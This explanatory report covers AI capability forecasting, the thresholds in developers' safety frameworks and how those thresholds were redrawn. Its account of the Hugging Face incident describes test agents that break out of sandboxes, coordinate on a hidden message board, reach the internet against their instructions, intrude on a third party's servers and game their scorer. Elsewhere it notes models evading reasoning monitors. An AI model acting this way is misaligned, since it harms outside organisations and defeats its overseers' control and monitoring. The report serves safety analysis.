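### What can be predicted

When a language model learns to predict text, developers measure its average error, called the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a regular curve as developers add computation, data and model size. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, but warned that some abilities were still hard to predict. For example, larger models had done worse than smaller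 ones on one reasoning test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman based their proposed capability limits partly on perplexity, which expresses the loss in another form, with lower values being better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely words. Developers can forecast perplexity well, which helps with planning. But it is an average over all kinds of text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in virology or hacking. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that they come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

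Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would not need to predict any particular dangerous skill, but they would need to predict how well their monitoring will work on a more capable model.

Broad indices are also fairly predictable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, estimates that the best score was growing by about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so a simple extrapolation gives about 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167. It was also the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, which nobody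 could have predicted from the index.

Researchers disagree about whether particular skills appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of examples. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that many of these sudden gains came from how researchers scored the tests, because an all-or-nothing score can jump while the underlying skill improves steadily.

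The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small company network, shows how this can happen. If a model completes each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes the whole attack in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. At 90% per step it finishes in about 3% of attempts, and at 98% in about 52%. Testers who recorded only complete attacks would see almost no successes and then a sudden rise, even if the model had been improving steadily. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, so it can see progress before any model finishes.

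Schaeffer and colleagues gave testers a practical way to get earlier warning, which is to count the steps a model completes. But the danger can still arrive suddenly, because many attacks do no harm until every step succeeds. Testers also have to know the steps in advance to count them, which is hardest when a model finds a route they hadn't thought of.

### The forecasting record

Cybersecurity is a good test of forecasts because several groups have measured progress and published their trends. AISI uses a time horizon like METR's, but for hacking tasks and at a success rate of 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* repeated that figure for the public. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. The new estimate looked robust because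 it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

A rough calculation shows that the trends predicted eight-hour tasks more than a year too late. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings. Models would reach eight hours around the end of 2028 if the doubling time were eight months, and in the second half of 2027 if it were 4.7 months. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of about eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, but these are unlikely to explain an error that large.

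Other groups have found different rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a hacking series by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts. METR's series covers software tasks in general. The table shows how much growth each doubling time implies over a year.

| Series | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
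|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, hacking, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR, software at 50% success, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, software at 50% success, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
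| METR's data at 80% success, since late 2024, as AISI calculates it | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

In January 2026, METR published two growth rates, one based on its full history and one on recent models. Someone who planned safeguards using the full history would have expected less than fourfold growth in a year, while the rate for recent models implied 17-fold growth. A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which is small compared with the gap between the rates. Because progress sped up after 2024, forecasts based on the full history were too slow, even though a longer record is normally a safer guide.

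AISI warns that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. It doesn't know whether the two models that beat its trend were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. It also can't tell how far ahead of the trend they were, because its task set has no task longer than 12 hours.

AISI's later forecast about a single test was also wrong. It spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that both models had solved it in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes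 AISI as saying that the network "was solved the first time we used it".

The test may explain part of this error. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including a misconfigured router that let the models reach protected services more easily than intended. AISI also turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and nobody was defending the network. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely on the same network, so the newer models must have been much better at the task. A success rate that goes from zero to 100% between one model and the next gives forecasters no trend to extrapolate. Counting steps would have been difficult here, because AISI deliberately built the network without a planned route through it.

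Panels of experts have made similar mistakes. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Most experts in the institute's earlier biosecurity survey did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in 2025.

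But forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with language models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Both kinds of error would make sense if test scores rise faster than the practical help that people get from a model. A developer that forecasts only scores could then expect a model to cross a weapons threshold sooner than it will, because those thresholds depend on how much the model helps people. This error is less likely with hacking tests, because the model carries out the attack itself.

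### From High to Critical

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings show how much notice one threshold gave of the next. The company first treated a model as High on February 5, 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which it had not yet released. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. That was just under seven months after it first treated a model as High, and the August announcement came six months after.

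The two levels are supposed to be far apart. To reach High, a model need only help with existing routes to severe harm. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

Six months is useful notice if a company starts work on the Critical safeguards as soon as it declares High. But in February, nobody knew the interval would be six months. By AISI's estimate that month, the time horizon for hacking tasks would grow less than threefold in seven months, and nobody could tell from the trend that this growth would be enough to reach the Critical level.

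OpenAI got hardly any notice from the tests on Astra itself. It wrote that the results had come in "over the past few days" and that it had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. Its framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, and Astra was already in development. OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, so some work had been done without those protections.

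The interval is uncertain. OpenAI applied the High rating as a precaution, so the crossing may have come later, which would make the true interval shorter. An earlier model may also have crossed unnoticed, which would make it longer. A single interval in cybersecurity is also poor evidence about biology, where progress depends on different skills. OpenAI gave the public some advance notice about biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, it described the safeguards it was preparing, and about a month later it treated its ChatGPT agent as High.

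### Early-warning tests and required forecasts

Google DeepMind builds a buffer into its framework through "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that a model should reach before the critical capability level. A model that reaches the threshold might cross the critical level before the next round of tests. In the 2024 version, the company aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The alert therefore has to come more than a sixfold increase in compute before the critical level, or a model could pass both between two tests. In the 2025 versions, the company promises regular tests but sets no fixed multiple of compute.

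A separate alert threshold lets a company report that a model is close to a dangerous capability level without claiming that the model has reached it. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of its cybersecurity levels but not the level itself, and that it was speeding up its work on safeguards. This is more informative than reporting only whether a model has crossed a single threshold. But to decide where to set the alert, a company still needs the knowledge that Anthropic found it lacked in 2024.

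Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice divide each systemic risk into tiers. In their frameworks, they must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Anthropic's 2023 policy also required forecasts before each training run, including the chance of reaching the next level, but these were only for the company's leaders.

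A written forecast that a regulator can see is useful even when it is wrong, because the regulator can compare it with what happened. Suppose a developer makes ten forecasts, covering several tiers and half-year periods, each giving a 10% chance of a crossing. If four crossings follow, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, since ten independent 10% chances would produce four or more crossings only about 1% of the time. A developer that gives a vague range avoids this kind of check. An estimate of "between six months and four years" would be correct in nearly every case, but it would not help engineers decide when to have the safeguards ready.

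### Crossings before release

A model gains most of its abilities during training, well before customers can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. A model can cross a threshold during research, and some models never reach the public. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Anthropic's first policy covered early crossings by counting a model as dangerous if it had the relevant abilities at any stage of training, including before it had learned to refuse harmful requests.

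Sabotage and automated research can become dangerous while only the company's own staff use a model, so a forecast of the next public release does not predict when those risks will begin.

Outsiders usually learn that a model has crossed a threshold after it happens. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. That determination may come some time after the model gained the ability. At 15-fold yearly growth, effective compute rises by about a quarter in 30 days, so the company could be training a more capable model by the time it publishes the analysis.

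OpenAI has responded by relying less on knowing when a model crosses a threshold. It now trains its frontier models in isolated environments without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It relies on containment and monitoring during training because it can't yet be confident of a new model's alignment. These precautions apply before anyone knows what the model can do, so failing to foresee a crossing does less damage. They still have to work on a model that may be more capable than any used to test them.

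## Has danger begun where the thresholds said it would?

A threshold can be wrong because models below it do serious damage or because models above it turn out to do little harm. 2026 provided possible examples of both. None of these events was a catastrophe under the policies' definitions, so they can show whether dangerous behaviour begins at the thresholds, but they can't test a prediction about human extinction.

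### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets. An agent here is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls it the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents.

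OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access, but all could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. In May, agents in earlier training runs had found they could leave messages for one another on that server. By May 26, some had also used it to reach the internet.

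OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. The package server failed on July 4, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July failure did not realise how much the agents had communicated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

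The agents were back on the internet by July 8. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems. They went from a single server to that level of access in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. It did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

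Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give an outside account. Two work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators couldn't read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. It was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

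### How OpenAI had rated the models

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. OpenAI's technical report gives no rating for the research model, which it describes as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and for working with other agents.

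OpenAI says that Astra, the model it later rated Critical, took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But on July 19, in the same month as the attack, agents running on another unreleased model from Astra's family found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI points out that this model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

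These ratings could mean that serious danger arrived before the Critical threshold, or that the research model had already crossed it and nobody had noticed. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents found unknown flaws and successfully attacked hardened systems, which sounds close to the framework's description of a Critical model.

The case for an unnoticed crossing is weaker than it first looks, because hundreds of agents carried out the attack together, using some passwords that other people had left exposed on the internet. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. The attack may therefore have come from models each below Critical. If so, a developer that tests one agent at a time can correctly find that a model is below a threshold, even though many copies of it working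 together exceed that threshold. Testing the research model again might settle the question, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, and Wijk and colleagues never had access to it.

OpenAI had not rated either model Critical, so its framework did not yet require safeguards during development. The agents were still in testing, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The company has since begun applying part of this protection below the Critical level. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by reward).

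The attack did not refute the thresholds. OpenAI defines both levels by their connection to severe harm, and the attack fell far short of the scale of death or damage that the company means by that. But a High rating did not mean that a model was safe to test with its safeguards off.

### Capability, access, faulty tests and propensity

The attack required a lot of skill. The agents found previously unknown flaws in professionally maintained software and combined them to break out of OpenAI's systems and into someone else's. Less capable models would probably have failed to escape the sandbox however hard they tried, so a capability threshold was at least based on something relevant.

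The agents also needed access. The package server let them reach each other and the internet, and the test ran without the protections used for OpenAI's commercial products. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both findings come from OpenAI, which had by then improved its monitors with the incident in mind.

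Faulty tests gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Many already had the answer they needed but believed that a scoring program would check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

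The remaining factor was propensity. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that the training had sometimes rewarded cheating, such as copying a hidden answer, and that attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more common as a result. During the attack, agents often wrote that their actions were out of bounds but continued anyway. One hesitated on the grounds that it should not harm real systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

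Propensity also depended on the situation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so at most a few per cent took part in the attack, about 700 in all. But of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined it. This comparison exaggerates the board's influence, because agents that were already trying to cheat were more likely to find it. Some agents read the messages and refused to help. Even so, a developer that measured propensity only in isolated agents could have badly underestimated how this group would behave.

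OpenAI later built a test that separates propensity from capability. *Path to Astra* describes giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks, along with tempting targets outside the assignment. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests. Astra, the more capable model, never did. By this measure, the model below the Critical threshold was more dangerous. But the result covers only one kind of temptation, and a model that recognises a trap may avoid it for that reason alone.

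The incident also tells us little about how far such agents would go. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances. Both investigations describe deception aimed almost entirely at the automated scorer, with little sign of attempts to fool people. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks it might be the last one we get. They have good reason to worry about loss of control, since agents coordinated in secret and got out of a sandbox, and their developer did not find out for a week. But the agents were trying to get a better test score, and a catastrophe through sabotage would require an aim that led them to do far greater harm.

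### Breaches at other organisations

Anthropic disclosed similar breaches on July 30. According to Anadolu Agency, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 runs of its cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues say that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

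These cases make it less likely that the attack on Hugging Face came from a quirk of one research model. They don't show how often agents do this in ordinary use, because they come from hacking tests, in which a model is told to break into something and may have fewer safeguards.

Anthropic's breaches can't be compared with a threshold, since its policy has none for cybersecurity. The closest threshold is the one for misaligned systems, but a model can break into three organisations by mistake during a test without coming near the kind of sabotage that threshold describes.

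### Astra's route to the public

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. It had not yet rated the model, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that more tests would follow. The attack on Hugging Face had ended more than three weeks before the announcement. Agents had first reached the internet about six weeks before that attack, so their behaviour gave an earlier warning than the threshold did, though it came from models other than Astra.

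OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but the company worried that the model might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws nobody had reported. Specialists also watched it build complete attacks on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. This evidence is stronger than a high benchmark score because the targets were real software and the flaws were new.

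In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release. Two days later, and less than four weeks after the first warning, it released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public can use the model for defensive work such as checking code for weaknesses, while the safeguards block requests to build attacks. OpenAI planned to give trusted security specialists more access in stages.

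So the Critical rating delayed parts of Astra's development and limited what most customers could do with it, but they still got access. This is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which ties release to the strength of the safeguards, so the public safety of a Critical model depends on how well those safeguards hold. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks seeking forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% still have to get past separate classifiers and account checks, but a patient attacker can try many times.

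OpenAI did hold back a release that autumn, partly because of the model's behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17 with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

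OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Sol as the company's "go-to model for everyday work". A Critical rating, which had been exceptional eleven weeks earlier, now applied to a product for routine office tasks. Some safeguards had also become harder to rely on. OpenAI reported that both new models at first resisted jailbreaks less well, which led it to adjust what they refuse. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

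### Why no catastrophe has followed

The public has used models treated as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, and one rated Critical for only about three months. The record is longer in biology. Anthropic has applied its stricter weapons safeguards to models in public use since May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's first biological threshold. OpenAI began treating a public model as High in biology two months later. None of these releases is known to have led to a catastrophe.

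One explanation is that the safeguards worked. The thresholds may also have been cautious, so that models just above them are not yet very dangerous. Or too little time may have passed for a rare event to happen. The table shows what we would expect to see under each explanation.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards worked | Capable people try to misuse the models and fail; harm rises wherever the safeguards are missing | Records of serious attempts that the safeguards stopped; attacks that follow a leak of weights or a widely shared jailbreak |
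| The thresholds were cautious | Harm stays low even without safeguards | Trials in which unrestricted models give people little practical help; no rise in attacks after equally capable open models spread |
| Too little time has passed | Attempts are rare or take years to prepare | Police and intelligence reports of plots in progress; harm that appears only after a long delay |

All three could be partly true, and the balance may differ between biology and cybersecurity.

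In biology, the absence of a large engineered epidemic so far proves almost nothing about whether the danger has begun. Righetti's central estimate of the annual chance of such an epidemic was 1.05% if AI had crossed his two hypothetical thresholds without new safeguards, and 0.15% if it had not. Over 18 months, the chance of seeing no epidemic is about 98.4% in the first case and 99.8% in the second. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should now put the first at about 49.7%. It would take roughly 77 years without an epidemic to lower that to one third.

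We can learn more by measuring uplift directly than by waiting. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gives some support to the idea that the biological threshold was cautious, but the trial was small and tested models from mid-2025. A similar trial of current models with their safeguards off would let us distinguish a cautious threshold from effective safeguards.

Cyberattacks happen every day, so an effect on them should show up sooner, but it may still be hard to see. Unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would raise the yearly cost of cybercrime by about 13%, according to Anterola and colleagues' central figures. That rise could easily go unnoticed, because the top of their range for the existing cost is ten times the bottom. Investigators would learn more from individual attacks where they could establish which model the attackers used and how it helped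 them.

The evidence for the safeguards explanation is mostly indirect. Developers publish how often their models refuse test requests, which doesn't show how many people with real plans gave up or failed. Even a full count of blocked requests would include curious users and security researchers who never planned an attack. The attack on Hugging Face gives this explanation some support, since it happened where OpenAI had removed its usual protections, and restoring some of them sharply reduced the behaviour in later tests. But the attack involved agents acting on their own, so it is weaker evidence of how well safeguards stop a human criminal.

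Open models may eventually provide a better test. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities its agents showed in July soon. Anyone will be able to run the open-source models without a developer's safeguards. If attacks then rise sharply, the safeguards on closed models were probably preventing harm. If attacks don't rise over several years, the thresholds were probably cautious, although defenders will have better AI by then and may be stopping attacks that would have succeeded in 2026.

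## Why have the thresholds been redrawn, and what has replaced fixed levels?

A developer can move a threshold because it is in the wrong place, or because it is well placed but inconvenient. Anthropic publishes its old policies and a log of its changes, so outsiders can trace a threshold across versions and compare the company's reasons for changing it with the models it was about to release.

### From self-replication to automated research

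Anthropic's first policy (2023) addressed the danger that a model might copy itself and keep itself running without human help. It called for ASL-3 protections once a model showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. The tasks covered basic skills for gathering resources and surviving in the real world, with nobody trying to stop the model. Anyone with the list and the test results could have checked whether a model had reached the threshold.

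In October 2024, Anthropic demoted this trigger to a "checkpoint", which it defined as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on safeguards, but would not automatically apply stricter protections. Anthropic said it had picked self-replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that the abilities it had first described did not need ASL-3 protections.

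The same version introduced a threshold for AI research. A model would reach this threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. A model might meet the first condition well before the second. A laboratory could give a model the work of its most junior staff and still progress at much the same pace, because senior people choose the experiments and the supply of chips limits how many they can run.

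Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold into two levels in March 2025. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. It required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument in which the company identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. The upper level, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development. It required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to keep state-level attackers from stealing the model's weights.

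Anthropic also quantified dramatic acceleration. It estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, that better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after training contributed about threefold. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year. Two years of such growth in a single year would be 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The result depends heavily on the figure for improvements after training, which was an informal estimate. If that figure were two, normal growth would be about 24-fold a year, and doubling the pace would give only about 550-fold growth.

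In February 2026, Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold from its policy and kept only the upper level, which it now describes as the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". It also dropped its old commitment to pause, and now recommends security against states for the whole industry instead of requiring it of itself.

### The level that Claude Opus 4.6 approached

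Two weeks before that rewrite, Anthropic had ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the level of an entry-level researcher, using assessments it called "more subjective than we would like". This level is hard to assess partly because it is hard to define. Colleagues advise new researchers and catch their mistakes, so assessors have to decide how much help a model can get and still count as doing the job.

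Anthropic would have had to do little more if it had declared that Opus 4.6 had reached the level, though removing a level just as its models were approaching it looks suspicious. The company already had ASL-3 security, and its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 covered much of what an affirmative case would need. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable.

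Anthropic removed the lower level and kept the upper one, but dropped the upper level's expensive security requirement. Critics have a stronger complaint about the lost requirement than about the lost level. Losing the lower level still mattered, because a company that reaches a lower level first gets some notice before it reaches the higher one. Since February, the policy has stated that adding thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure may be sensible.

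### Two rewordings

Readers soon found that the February wording could refer to AI doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, clarified that it referred to the pace of progress. It also added the other way to reach the threshold, through models that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost.

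In the April version, Anthropic also changed the baseline. It would now compare progress with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", instead of with progress from 2018 to 2024. On its website, Anthropic said that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. It says much the same in the policy's changelog, but acknowledges there that the new definition involves "some substantive changes".

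The new baseline raised a further question about what counts as doubling the pace of progress. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 81-fold growth. Eighteenfold growth would amount to only about 1.3 normal years of progress. Now suppose that chips and money became scarce, so that effective compute would grow only threefold a year without AI tools, and that the tools brought it back up to ninefold. Because 3 × 3 = 9, AI would have doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, even though the laboratory would be progressing no faster than before.

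Under the April wording, this laboratory could well have met the threshold. On July 8, Anthropic ruled that such a case does not count. The pace must now also be double the fastest extended rate the company has seen without significant help from AI. If that rate was ninefold, the laboratory in the example would need 81-fold growth. Anthropic also tightened the last part of the definition, which in April required only that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". Since July, that further acceleration has to seem likely.

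Anthropic's reason is that it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", when AI systems that improve AI start making progress faster and faster. If other causes keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, there is good reason to expect steady progress to continue. This reading makes sense for a threshold concerned with runaway speed. The company admitted in the same note that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning it is hard to turn into something measurable.

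### What the July definition could miss

Steady progress can hide the potential for a sudden jump. In the example, AI tools double whatever pace the supply of chips and money allows. If the shortage ended and the underlying rate returned to ninefold, the same tools would produce 81-fold growth without any improvement in the models. Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, so it could act before the jump, but it would have to forecast both the chip market and its models' abilities.

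The overall pace is also a poor measure of how much of the research AI is doing. In the example, AI accounts for half the progress, so employees might understand less and less about how their company builds its models, and a misaligned model would have many chances to interfere. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems covers this danger. But a company whose models did most, though not all, of its research could stay below the automated R&D threshold as long as its progress remained steady.

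The definition also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. If new chips doubled the pace instead, the threshold would not be met, even though safety researchers would have just as little time to study each new model. Anthropic has reason to include this condition, because extra chips don't create more chips, while AI systems that are better at research might create still better ones. The condition makes the threshold a better test of self-improvement but a worse test of whether safety work can keep up.

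The company must also decide which past years were free of "significant" help from AI, a word the policy does not define. Suppose that effective compute grew ninefold a year before programmers had AI assistants and 15-fold a year once they had early ones. If the company decides that the early assistants' help was not significant, its fastest past rate is 15-fold. Doubling the pace would then mean 225-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold.

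Finally, it takes time to confirm that progress has sped up. If effective compute grows 81-fold a year, it grows ninefold in six months, so a company that waited six months for confirmation would already have made a normal year's progress. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It could still declare in November that it had met the threshold, without waiting for such confirmation, because it relied partly on expectations for future models.

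The date a threshold is crossed therefore depends partly on when the company is willing to make a forecast. Assessors struggled to judge whether Opus 4.6 could do a job, and for Opus 5.5 they had to judge how fast a whole company was progressing, which no test of a single model can establish. The newer definition is more precise, but applying it still takes a good deal of judgement.

### The threshold for novel weapons

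Anthropic has also revised its higher weapons threshold, which it introduced in March 2025 to cover substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A model would reach it by enabling people with the skills of new biology PhDs to approach what a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team can do. In February 2026, the company replaced state programmes with "threat actors" in general and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from both of its weapons thresholds. It changed the wording again on May 26, and that wording remains in version 3.4.

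| | February to May 2026 | Since May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly" helps people create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Functionally substitutes for scarce human expertise, from design to release |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes |
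| Potential damage | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What the help is compared with | Not stated | A world without one of a small number of top specialists, and with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The May wording requires more help from the model but accepts a less destructive weapon. A model that greatly speeds up a team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but leaves the team still needing a world-leading specialist, would have met the old threshold but not the new one. The reverse is true of a model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19. So the wording alone is not enough to tell whether the change made the models Anthropic was building more or less likely to cross the threshold.

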